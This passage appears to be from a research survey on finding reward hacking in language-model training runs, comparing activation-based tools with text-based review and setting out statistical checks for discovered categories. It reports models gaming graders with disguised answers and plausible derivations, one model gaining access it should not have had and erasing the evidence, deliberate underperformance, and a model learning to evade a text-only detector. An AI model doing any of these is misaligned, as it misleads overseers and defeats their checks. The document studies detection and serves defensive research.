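The main argument for using internals is that a model can hack a reward without revealing it in its text. For example, the maths model copied a disguised answer and then wrote a plausible derivation. GRIFT, which clusters gradients, detected that kind of hacking better than judges reading the text, though its advantage might have been smaller against a stronger judge.

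*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes two cases from real audits. In the first, researchers used NLAs, which translate activations into text, during Claude Opus 4.8's training to find cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader even though neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading. In the second, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gained access rights it should not have had and then removed evidence of this. The NLA's output described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. Both actions were visible in the trajectory, so the NLA mainly added evidence about the motive.

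The Opus case is closer to something only internals could reveal. But Anthropic's system card for that model describes the evidence of unspoken reasoning about graders as preliminary, and reports that the model's tendency to reason about grading seemed to affect its behaviour only modestly. A model can also think about a grader without cheating.

Whether internals add anything can depend on how capable the text's reader is. Bazzani and Mossing tested how well Qwen3-8B could identify the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of a student writing in English. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, it was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B when both read only the text. An internal tool may therefore beat a weak text reader without revealing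 anything that a strong one would miss. This matters less for a hidden motive, which even a strong reader may be unable to infer from the text.

In another test, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Descriptions of the invented passages sometimes included phrases such as "mock license records". Averaging activations over a window of tokens made these signs easier to find, until the window became longer than the invented passage. Averaging also reduces the number of descriptions needed. With one 500-token description for every 64 tokens, a 10,000-token trajectory needs about 78,000 tokens of description instead of five million. But averaging weakens short signals. As the window grew, the NLA less often recovered a secret word that was represented mostly at one position.

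Internals may have another advantage when developers use a detector during training. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors on labelled coding trajectories and found that a model could evade a detector limited to visible text once training penalised whatever the detector flagged. A detector based on activations and simple features of the code stayed accurate during training, and it added only 8 milliseconds because it reused activations the model had already computed. However, this evidence concerns known types of cheating, and internal monitors can also fail. When the RET researchers added their monitor's score directly to the training loss, hacking eventually returned.

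### Studies that have compared the two

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, February 2026) compared two ways of finding differences between models from their responses to the same 1,000 prompts. In the text method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of responses, and an algorithm clusters them. In the SAE method, a separate model reads the responses, and an SAE shows which features differ most. The differences the two methods found were about equally accurate and frequent, but the methods described them differently. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the text method reported that one used more tables, while the SAE method reported that it used more of the characters that draw tables.

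Only the text method found that a model trained on risky financial advice gave shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. Neither method found that another model had learned to assume its user was female, because the assumption did not appear in its responses to these prompts. The SAE could not have revealed it, because it had access only to the text and not to the activations of the model that wrote it.

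*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (December 2025) reported a different result. An SAE found larger differences between models than two text methods did, and at a lower cost. Kempf and colleagues used an improved text method, so the conclusion may depend on how much work goes into each method. In the Diplomacy study, SAE features also produced more useful hypotheses than summaries of the trajectories did.

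*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a fair test in 2026. It tested 56 models with planted behaviours, which included flattery and secret political loyalties, and the models had learned not to admit to them. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model without knowing its planted behaviour. The agent could write 25,000 tokens before making ten guesses, and the researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and tool.

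The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations using ordinary conversation alone. The three best tools used only text and reached 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0%. They had another model write many varied prompts and collected the replies for the agent to read. Tools that read or changed activations did worse, although they helped with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents about their behaviour and then given the weaker training against confessing. SAEs helped little on any kind of model.

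The comparison provides only limited evidence about finding reward hacking. The agent could question the models freely, whereas an analyst of a training run often has only the trajectories. The token limit excluded the tools' output and the tokens used by the model that wrote the extra prompts. This probably favoured the best text tools. Sheshadri and colleagues had also developed their tools on models with six of the 14 behaviours. The models had learned these behaviours from transcripts and documents written for the purpose, not by exploiting a flawed reward.

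*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted. A language model read 30 responses to each of many prompts and picked out unexpected behaviour, and an agent then edited the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed two parameters. The method produced thousands of explanations from text alone, at about $1 to $2 per investigation.

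The researchers then asked other agents to predict which edits would change the behaviour. The agents predicted no better with an NLA, an SAE or a model trained to answer questions about activations than with the transcript alone. The tools' output often mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely indicated that one caused the other. This is a serious negative result for explaining a known behaviour, but the experiment did not test whether the same tools could help someone notice a behaviour in the first place.

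### A fair test for reward hacking

A fair test would give three teams the same trajectories, the same time to review them and the same language models to help. The first team would work only from the text. The second would also have the activations of the model that wrote it, since a developer with access to internals would still read the trajectories. The third would instead use activations from a separate model that only reads the text, a comparison the SAE studies leave out. If the third team did as well as the second, the benefit would come from a better way of searching text, not from information available only inside the original model.

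Independent researchers should prepare the environments and choose the loopholes after the teams have settled on their methods. The models should learn the exploits through reinforcement learning, without the prompts describing them. Some exploits should be visible in the code. Others should leave little trace in the written reasoning, with their occurrence established by a check such as the swapped-hint test. The exploits should also vary in frequency, for example from 10% to 0.1% of trajectories. A few collections should contain no known exploit, to show how often each team reports one anyway.

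A test of these methods has to count the work of preparation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which one team tried to find out which models were deliberately underperforming. The team did not use SAEs because training one for each model would have taken too much time and effort. A test that supplied trained SAEs would leave out this work, just as one that supplied finished action summaries would leave out part of the work Hodoscope requires.

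Each team should describe every exploit it finds, and people who do not know which team wrote the description should use it to look for further cases in new trajectories. Comparing honest and hacked attempts at the same task, as Jiang and colleagues did, would prevent a team from succeeding merely by recognising which tasks have loopholes. The main score would be the number of exploits each team found within the time limit. The results would also include each team's false reports and the time to its first correct one.

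The test would need a fairly large number of exploits. Suppose there are 20, and the text team finds 12 of them. The team with internals finds 16, including five that the text team missed, but misses one that the text team found. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to one, in either direction, would occur about 22% of the time, so this result would be only weak evidence that internals help. None of the studies reported here includes such a test on reward hacking.

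## Checking that a discovered category is real

A category found by a clustering algorithm or an SAE is only a candidate. Before a developer changes an environment because of it, someone has to confirm that the category recurs in new trajectories and that its members really contain reward hacking. It makes sense to start with the quick and easy checks, because a category that fails one of them doesn't justify replaying trajectories or repairing an environment.

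### Separate trajectories for fitting, naming and testing

An analyst who names a cluster after reading its members will nearly always find that the name fits those same members. A safer way to decide whether a category is worth pursuing is to fit the clusters on one set of trajectories, name them on a second and test them on a third. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did this in the RET experiments, so their choice of hack-associated groups could not inflate the results on the third set. Wang and colleagues appear to have fitted GRIFT's clusters to the same responses on which they measured F1. That is a fair test of sorting a fixed batch, but it doesn't show that the same cluster centres would sort a new batch equally well.

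The split should keep related trajectories together. If one attempt at a problem is in the first set and another is in the third, a cluster can appear to generalise when it only reflects the problem they share. In the Diplomacy runs of Yan and colleagues, the other players had the same random seed within each group of 16 trajectories, so each group should stay in one set. Splitting by token would be worse, because neighbouring tokens come from the same passage.

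An analyst who rewrites a category's definition after reading its failures on a test set needs new trajectories to test the new version, because the old test set is no longer independent of the definition.

### Why ordinary significance tests fail after clustering

A significance test showing that two clusters' activations differ is weak evidence that either cluster is a real category. K-means groups similar activations together, so the test will usually find a difference between clusters even when the data contain no real categories.

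Suppose an analyst draws 100 numbers from a single bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. K-means with $k = 2$ splits them near zero into two groups of about 50, with averages of about $-0.8$ and $0.8$. If the groups had been chosen in advance, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{1/50 + 1/50} = 0.2$. The observed difference of 1.6 is eight times as large, so a test that treats the groups as chosen in advance strongly rejects a single population, even though all the numbers came from one.

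Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, simulated 2,000 data sets of 100 points with no real groups, and the ordinary test produced far too many small p-values. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, found the same for k-means. Fitting the clusters on half of the data and running the test on the other half does not solve the problem, because each new point still joins the cluster it most resembles. In the bell-curve example, new negative numbers would go to one cluster and new positive numbers to the other, so the averages would again differ by about 1.6.

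Gao and colleagues correct for this by comparing the difference only with data that would have produced the same clusters:

$$p = P\big(\lVert \bar X_1 - \bar X_2 \rVert \ge \lVert \bar x_1 - \bar x_2 \rVert \;\big|\; \text{same clusters}\big).$$

Here $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_2$ are the observed cluster averages, and $\bar X_1$ and $\bar X_2$ are the averages in random data with no true difference between the clusters. In one of the paper's examples, the averages were 4 units apart, and the algorithm would have found the same two clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. The corrected p-value is therefore the probability that the distance in random data is at least 4, given that it is at least 2.8. For example, if the probability of a distance of at least 4 were 0.0001 and that of at least 2.8 were 0.0004, the ordinary p-value would be 0.0001 but the corrected one would be 0.25. The published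 method also conditions on other aspects of the data to make the calculation possible, which can make real differences harder to detect.

The correction assumes independent observations with normally distributed noise of the same size in every direction. Activations from neighbouring tokens are not independent, so even the corrected p-values may be unreliable for them. The same problem makes an ordinary t-test invalid when an analyst clusters trajectories by their SAE features and then tests which features differ between the clusters, as *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) explains.

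A simpler solution is to test something the clustering did not use, such as whether a cluster's members fooled the grader more often than other trajectories did. If these verdicts were unrelated to the activations, clusters built only from activations could match them only by chance, so an ordinary test works. But if the analyst uses these verdicts to choose whichever of the 64 clusters has the most hacks, the test needs fresh verdicts from the third set.

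### Testing many features at once

The same kind of selection happens when an analyst searches a large SAE for features that changed during training. If none of 262,000 features had changed, testing them all at the 5% level would still yield about 13,100 false alarms. In the Diplomacy study each feature had eight scores, and an analyst who tested all eight and kept the best would get more false alarms. If the scores were independent, each feature would have a $1 - 0.95^8 \approx 34\%$ chance of at least one false alarm, and about 88,000 features would be flagged. The scores overlap heavily, so the true number would be between 13,100 and 88,000.

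The strictest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 262,000 tests, the threshold becomes $0.05/262{,}000 \approx 0.0000002$. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it could also discard a feature for a rare exploit. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the features it selects. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $i$ for which

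$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q,$$

and keeps the first $i$ features. With $q = 0.1$, about a tenth of the selected features may be false alarms, which is acceptable if someone is going to read them all anyway.

Both corrections require valid p-values. Trajectories from the same training step share a model and may share opponents, so 900 trajectories from 25 steps contain less evidence about change over time than 900 independent ones would. Shuffling the order of whole steps, instead of individual trajectories, shows more realistically how strong a trend can arise by chance.

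It is often better to use the large search only to choose a few candidates, then test those on new trajectories. For 29 candidates, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0017, which is much easier to reach than the threshold for the full search. When Yan and colleagues tested 29 hypotheses from groups of SAE features, 26 passed at the 5% level. If all 29 had been useless, one or two would be expected to pass.

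### Repeating the clustering

K-means can give different answers on the same data because it starts from randomly chosen observations. Chen and Witten explain that it is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum, and that another starting point may lead to a better solution. Repeating the procedure with other seeds and other numbers of clusters helps an analyst decide whether to keep a category or treat it as an accident of one run.

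Measures of overall agreement, such as normalised mutual information, are not enough for this. In a sample of 10,000 trajectories, a cluster of 50 could disappear completely with little effect on the overall score. A more direct measure compares the cluster $A$ from one run with its best match $B$ in another:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If cluster $A$ has 60 members, cluster $B$ has 70, and they share 50, their Jaccard similarity is $J = 50/80 \approx 0.63$. A real category may split when the number of clusters increases, for example into planning an exploit and writing the code for it. The relevant test is then whether most members of the smaller clusters came from the original one.

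The evidence for a cluster's name can be less stable than the cluster itself. Wang and colleagues ran GRIFT with four seeds at each checkpoint. On mathematics at step 15, the swapped-hint test showed that 75% of the supposedly honest cluster was honest, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points between seeds. The judge's figure, based on the 16 responses nearest the centre, averaged 77% with a standard deviation of 13 points, or about two responses in 16. The cluster's composition barely changed between seeds, but an analyst who relied on the judge's figure from a single seed could have got quite a different impression of it.

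The choice of algorithm can matter more than the seed. On mathematics at step 10, k-means with two clusters had an F1 of 75%, while HDBSCAN and two forms of spectral clustering all had 56.5%, probably because each put nearly everything in one group. A category that appears under only one algorithm may still be real, but it needs stronger evidence from elsewhere. Stability alone is weak evidence of hacking, since responses with the same formatting may also form a stable cluster.

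### Writing a definition that a stranger can apply

A category needs a written definition that someone can apply to a trajectory without seeing its activations. "Tampering with the evaluation" is too vague, because two readers could disagree about whether it covers an agent that deletes a test script after finishing its work. "The submitted code ends the test process with a success code before the tests have compared any output" is much easier to apply. The definition should also specify whether to include failed attempts and exploits that the model considered but rejected.

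Automatically generated names rarely specify what belongs in a cluster. In the RET experiments, the naming model was instructed to make each cluster's name clearly distinguishable from the others in its group, so a name may describe only how the cluster differs from its neighbours.

Asking people whether a definition seems clear is not a sufficient test. Yan and colleagues asked three developers whether they could "easily and unambiguously" apply each hypothesis to new examples. The developers answered yes for 86% of the hypotheses from summaries, 83% of those from groups of SAE features and 72% of those from single features. Yet the hypotheses from summaries helped judges least.

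A better test is to have two people independently apply the definition to a shuffled mix of trajectories. The mix should contain random members of the cluster, trajectories just outside it and trajectories far from it, and the two people should not know which are which. They should be able to answer "unclear", as GRIFT's judge could. If they often disagree with each other, the definition needs rewriting. If they agree with each other but not with the cluster, the definition may still describe a real behaviour that the cluster captures badly.

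### Confirming the behaviour outside the representation

Readers can agree on what an agent did and still be wrong about whether it earned any reward. Rules can confirm simple facts, such as whether the code contains an exit call, but it takes more to show that the call fooled the grader. One way is to replay the submission on the original grader and on a version with the suspected loophole closed:

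| Original grader | Repaired grader | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | The exploit earned the reward |
| Pass | Pass | The solution works, even if it also contains an exploit |
| Fail | Fail | An honest failure, or an exploit that did not work |
| Fail | Pass | The original grader rejected a correct solution, or the repair is faulty |

Replaying known honest solutions as well helps detect a faulty repair. Replaying only the final code may not be enough for agents that use the network or change files as they work. Rerunning the whole task in a repaired environment, as the maintainers of Commit0 did, covers more of these cases. Retraining without the suspected examples can test where a behaviour came from, and changing activations can test whether a feature influences it. Neither test replaces checking that the behaviour fooled the grader.

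Failed attempts can be common. *BenchShield* (2026) reports that 314 of 456 agent trajectories (69%) contained reward hacking. In one set of annotators' notes from the study, roughly half described attempts that relied on a property of the workspace that the grader never took into account. The annotators could tell only because the reward records and the grader's output had been saved. The ordinary logs linked almost none of the attempts to the reward, so developers who want to confirm exploits later need to save both during the run.

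*Terminal Wrench* also shows how candidates can drop out under closer examination. The researchers told agents to look for ways to pass the grader without solving the task as intended, and a judge classified more than 40,000 attempts on 1,860 tasks. The researchers then ran more attempts on the 395 tasks with at least one apparent hack. After further classification and spot checks by hand, they confirmed 331 as hackable, dropping about one in six.

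### How many members to read

Once there is a reliable way to confirm a hack, an analyst can estimate the category's precision, the share of its members that are hacks. Precision determines whether developers can act on membership automatically or have to check every case. If all 16 examples nearest a cluster's centre are hacks, that is weak evidence about the whole cluster, because they are its most typical members rather than a random sample. Members near the edge may be quite different, as may have happened in GRIFT's coding experiments.

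Random members give a usable estimate. As an illustration, if 45 of 60 random members are hacks, the estimated precision is $\hat p = 0.75$. The Wilson interval gives the range of plausible values:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

With $n = 60$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 84%. A sample four times as large with the same proportion would narrow it to about 69% to 80%.

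The sample size in the formula should be the number of independent cases. If the 60 members are passages from only 12 trajectories, and passages from the same trajectory tend to get the same verdict, the evidence is closer to 9 hacks out of 12. The interval would be about 47% to 91%. Sampling one passage per trajectory avoids this problem.

Precision also has to be compared with the share of hacks among all trajectories. A precision of 75% is impressive if 1% of all trajectories are hacks, but no better than random selection if 75% are. Precision doesn't measure how many hacks the cluster misses. Suppose the cluster contains 400 trajectories, about 300 of them hacks, and another 9,600 trajectories lie outside it. The analyst reads 60 of those outside at random and finds no hacks. When a random sample of $n$ contains no hacks, the 95% upper limit on their share is roughly $3/n$, which here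 is 5%. Up to 480 hacks could therefore lie outside the cluster, in which case it would contain only 38% of all hacks.

### Hiding known exploits

The checks so far test categories the method has found, but a developer deciding whether to keep searching also needs to know what it tends to miss. One way to find out is to run the method on trajectories containing known exploits, without telling the analysts what those exploits are, and count how many they find.

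Zhong and colleagues ran a partial version of this test, in which the exploits were not hidden from the researchers. They used Hodoscope to compare about 7,000 actions by GPT-5 on ordinary SWE-bench tasks with about 26,000 on ImpossibleBench's altered tasks. They found separate clusters for changing tests, writing special cases and keeping extra state to game the tests. ImpossibleBench also describes a fourth strategy, redefining how values compare, which is not among the clusters they list. Hodoscope may have missed it, or GPT-5 may rarely have used it on these tasks. A recovery test should therefore begin with a list of the exploits present and how often each occurs.

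Hiding an exploit properly means removing it from the prompts, from any text used to train an encoder or SAE, and from the examples used to tune the method. Testing with only a few hidden exploits gives an imprecise estimate of the recovery rate. Recovering all three exploits in the UK AI Security Institute's environment would be consistent with a true rate as low as about 44%, by the same Wilson formula. Recovering 14 of 20 would give a range of about 48% to 85% for the true rate.

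Larger collections contain more exploits to hide. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines data from eleven public sources and sorts the behaviours into six broad categories. Because it keeps each source's original format, a clustering method might group the data by source instead of by exploit unless the analyst tests each source separately. In *Terminal Wrench*, the most common category, "hollow implementation", appears in 2,243 trajectories, but weakening security while reporting compliance appears in only 80. A recovery rate weighted by trajectories would mostly reflect the common category, so it is more useful to report recovery and frequency for each category.

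Known exploits may be easier to find than unknown ones, because somebody has already noticed them and because agents told to look for loopholes may discuss them openly. A high recovery rate for known exploits therefore probably overestimates the rate for exploits that nobody has noticed.

### Estimating what remains unseen

Ecologists have methods for estimating how many species they have missed in a forest. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how software testers use these methods, treating each kind of program behaviour as a species and estimating the chance that the next test reveals a new one. When the methods are applied to reward hacking, each confirmed hack is an individual whose species is its type of exploit.

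As an illustration, suppose 200 confirmed hacks include $f_1 = 6$ types seen exactly once and $f_2 = 3$ types seen exactly twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next hack is of an unseen type is

$$\hat p_0 = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{6}{200} = 3\%.$$

This is because, if we remove one of the 200 hacks at random, its type will be missing from the other 199 only if that type was seen once. Six types were seen once, so the probability is 6 in 200.

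The Chao1 estimate concerns the number of unseen types, $f_0$. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, give a short derivation. If every type turns up $\lambda$ times on average and the counts follow a Poisson distribution, then $f_1/f_0 \approx \lambda$ and $f_2/f_1 \approx \lambda/2$. Eliminating $\lambda$ gives

$$\hat f_0 = \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = \frac{6^2}{2 \times 3} = 6.$$

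So about six types remain. This is better read as "at least about six", because some exploits are much more common than others, and the formula then gives a lower bound in large samples. A bias-corrected version, $f_1(f_1-1)/\big(2(f_2+1)\big)$, gives 3.75, but its derivation assumes that all types are equally common.

Both estimates are uncertain in small samples. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the worst-case mean squared error of Good–Turing is about $0.61/n$. With 200 hacks, that is a typical error of about 5.5 percentage points, which is larger than the 3% estimate itself. Reducing the error to one point would take about 6,100 hacks. Chao1 is even more sensitive. It would give 32 unseen types instead of six if eight types had been seen once and one seen twice, and 1.6 if four had been seen once and five seen twice.

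In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) asked a language model 15 times which oil producer was a close ally of the United States. The answers fell into six groups, with three seen once and two seen twice. The researchers assumed that 21 other answers were possible, each with a probability of 1%. Good–Turing estimated the chance of a new answer at 20%, close to the assumed 21%. Chao1 estimated only 2.25 unseen answers, far below the assumed 21. A developer who treated Chao1 as a best guess instead of a lower bound would stop searching much too early.

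The sample has to be random too. Reinforcement learning produces many attempts at the same problem, and a model tends to repeat whatever earned a reward, so hacks arrive in batches. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes the same difficulty with grouped model outputs. Taking one hack per problem would help. The Good–Turing estimate also applies only to further hacks from the same mix of models and tasks, and a later checkpoint may produce a different mix. Hacks found by following Hodoscope's reading order are especially unsuitable, because that order skips near-duplicates, so too many types appear only once.

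The estimates also depend on what counts as one type. If two ways of exiting the test process count as separate types, there will probably be more types seen once, and both estimates will rise. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses a language model to group failures by how developers would mitigate them, a rule that is also practical for exploits. It also replaces the single estimate with an upper bound designed to hold throughout testing with 95% confidence, so testers can stop as soon as the bound is low enough. The method handles sessions with several failures, which matters here because 80 of the 314 hacking trajectories in *BenchShield* contained more than one independent exploit episode.

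Labelling errors have a large effect because an honest trajectory mislabelled as a hack often looks like a new type. Biologists have the same problem when a DNA sequencing error looks like a new species, and *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* proposes estimating the true number of species seen once instead of using the observed number. If three of the six types seen once in the illustration were honest trajectories, the Good–Turing estimate would fall to about 1.5% and the Chao1 estimate to 1.5 types. Rechecking every type seen once is therefore a good use of an analyst's time.

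Comparing two methods gives another estimate of the total number of types. If one finds 12 types, another finds 10, and they share eight, the estimate is $12 \times 10/8 = 15$, one more than the 14 they found between them. This assumes that one method finding a type doesn't change the chance that the other finds it. Two methods that both depend on the model openly discussing its exploit would miss many of the same types, and the estimate would be too low.

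Types that a method cannot see escape Good–Turing and Chao1 for a similar reason. Suppose type $j$ makes up a share $p_j$ of all hacks, and the method detects a hack of that type with probability $d_j$. Its share of the hacks that reach the analyst is

$$q_j = \frac{p_j d_j}{\sum_k p_k d_k}.$$

Good–Turing and Chao1 use only counts from this second population. If $d_j = 0$, then $q_j = 0$, and type $j$ never adds to $f_1$ or $f_2$, however common it is. For example, there might be ten exploits that the model always discusses and ten equally common ones that it carries out without comment. A method that detects only the first ten will eventually find each of them many times. Both estimates will then be zero, although half of all hacks are still undetected.

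To find types of reward hacking that the method missed, an analyst has to sample rewarded trajectories at random, including those the method classified as ordinary, and check them without relying on activations or the model's written account of its work. A second set of tests that the model has never encountered can reveal solutions that did not deserve their reward, whatever the exploit. Exploits that also pass the second set of tests will still go uncounted.

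## When structure in the representations is not behaviour

A category can recur in new trajectories and have a clear definition without reflecting anything the model did. Replaying the submissions on a repaired grader would eventually reveal this, but that takes a lot of work. False categories tend to have a few common causes, most of which have a recognisable sign and an easier test.

### Topic, length and format

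Activations depend on everything in the text, so a cluster may consist of long answers, attempts at string-processing problems or responses that end with a code block. Such a cluster can match the hacking labels well by accident. Suppose a model hacks 60% of string problems, because those have weak tests, and 10% of other problems. If string problems make up 90% of a cluster and 10% of the remaining data, hacks will make up 55% of the cluster and 15% of the rest. Yet the hacking rate for each kind of problem is the same inside the cluster as outside it.

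If an analyst can predict which attempts belong to a cluster from the problem, the length or the layout alone, the cluster may not reflect behaviour. Comparing hacked and honest attempts at the same problem, with similar lengths and formats, then shows whether the cluster captures anything else.

A score can depend almost entirely on the easy part of a task. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a study that used SAE features to reconstruct the board from the activations of a model trained on lists of chess moves. At an early layer, where probes found little information about the board, the reconstruction still scored 0.52 out of 1. Most of that came from pieces on their starting squares, which anyone can place without following the game. When the researchers left those squares out, the score fell to 0.01. A similar test for reward hacking would leave out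 file names and phrases that the model could have copied from the prompt.

A difference between two models can also look like a difference in behaviour. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* describes classifiers trained on SAE features from two versions of a model, one fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking and one on ordinary instructions. The labels recorded which version produced the activations, not whether a response contained a hack. In further versions fine-tuned on a mixture of the two datasets, the monitor's score generally rose with the share of hacking examples, as it would if the monitor detected either hacking or that training data. The monitor did agree fairly well with GPT-4o's verdicts on individual responses, with F1 scores of 76% to 96% for versions trained on some hacking examples. Comparing hacked and honest responses from the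 same version would be a more direct test.

### Groups that the algorithm creates

The clusters that k-means creates in data without real groups can appear to fit well. If $W_k$ is the total squared distance from the centres with $k$ clusters, the share of the variation that the clusters account for is

$$1 - \frac{W_k}{W_1}.$$

For the single bell curve that k-means split in two in the earlier example, this share is $2/\pi \approx 64\%$.

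To test whether real activations contain more structure than this, an analyst can generate artificial vectors from one bell-shaped distribution that matches the real activations' average and their spread in each direction, then cluster them in the same way. If two clusters account for 12% of the variation in the real activations and 11% to 13% in a hundred artificial sets, there is no evidence of two groups. A clearly higher share in the real data is evidence of some grouping, though the groups may still reflect words or formatting.

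The behaviour can be present even when clustering finds no separate groups. Writing special cases for tests is a matter of degree, and a model may move gradually from general code to hard-coded answers. K-means would cut this range at an arbitrary point, so a score for each response would describe the behaviour better than a cluster.

### Convincing descriptions of random networks

Automatic descriptions of SAE features can sound meaningful even when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and of several randomised versions of these models. One version had entirely random weights, another kept the learned vectors for individual tokens, and a third was the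 model before training. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then judged, from the description alone, whether highlighted tokens were the ones on which the feature had been active.

The scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped for the largest model and were further apart for smaller models. As a control, the researchers replaced each token's vector with new noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell close to chance. The descriptions therefore largely captured a regularity of the text that survives in a network with random weights.

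The networks did differ on another measure. In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens, whereas in the randomised models they mostly remained tied to one token or a few. SAE researchers emphasised the same point in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the paper. One argued that "activates on this token" is the easiest kind of description to verify, and observed that all three random-network features in the paper's appendix were of this kind. Anthropic had run a similar control on a one-layer model in 2023 and could make little sense of the features that were not tied to single tokens. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score for descriptions does not prove that SAEs learn something from trained models.

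The description "tampering with tests" is suspect if the feature it describes is active only on the token `conftest`. An analyst can test the description on innocent uses of that token and on tampering that does not involve it.

### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. One baseline fixed the feature directions at random values, and another did the same with the weights that determine when each feature is active. A third let the directions move, but kept their cosine similarity with their random starting points at 0.8 or above. The main tests used Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with about 74,000 features.

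| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classifying a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact while preserving others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These figures make SAEs look worse than they are, because the baseline whose directions can move is not very random. Suppose a starting direction $r$ is perpendicular to some useful direction $t$, as random directions nearly always are in a space of thousands of dimensions. Training could move $r$ to $0.8r + 0.6t$, which satisfies the restriction and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $t$. When the directions could not move, the variation explained fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

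The result was different for classifying a concept from one feature. In one setting, an SAE with completely fixed directions scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. A random direction that does so can still help an analyst find cases if it works on new trajectories, but it is poor evidence of how the model represents the behaviour.

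Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The evaluations have other problems. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, recommends abandoning two standard measures, both of which declined at some settings as an SAE received more training. Chanin also repeated each measure on an SAE for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B and calculated how large a difference must be to exceed the noise. The threshold was 0.016 for the accuracy of descriptions and 0.035 for classification from one feature. As a rough guide, the 0.03 advantage of trained SAEs in the accuracy of descriptions is probably real, but their 0.03 advantage in classification could be noise.

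Other tests separate trained from random more clearly. In the chess study, features from the trained model reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for features from an untrained model. Probes scored 0.98. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a trained SAE using 16 features at a time left 2.7% of the variation in one set of Earth-observation data unexplained, while fixed random directions left 22%. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), a trained SAE was clearly better at matching biomedical terms than a random dictionary of the same size.

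The most informative control for reward hacking would be to repeat the entire search with an SAE whose directions are random and count how many hacks analysts find. None of the studies reported here did this.

### The most prominent distinction

An unsupervised method may find a real distinction that the model did learn, but not the one the analyst wanted. Researchers first debated this problem over truth. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to read from a model's activations whether a statement is true, without using any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), answers each question both ways, giving the texts $x^+$ ("yes") and $x^-$ ("no"). It subtracts the average activation for each answer, so that the words "yes" and "no" no longer dominate. It then trains a probe $p$ to minimise the average of

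$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term penalises the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to one, and the second discourages it from always answering 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues tried to mislead one model by first showing it a series of wrong answers, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 82%.

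Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimise this loss by detecting something other than truth. Let $h$ be any property of a question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether it mentions a fruit. A probe with $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$ has probabilities that add up to one, and the smaller is always zero, so its loss is zero. The proof does not show that training will find such a probe.

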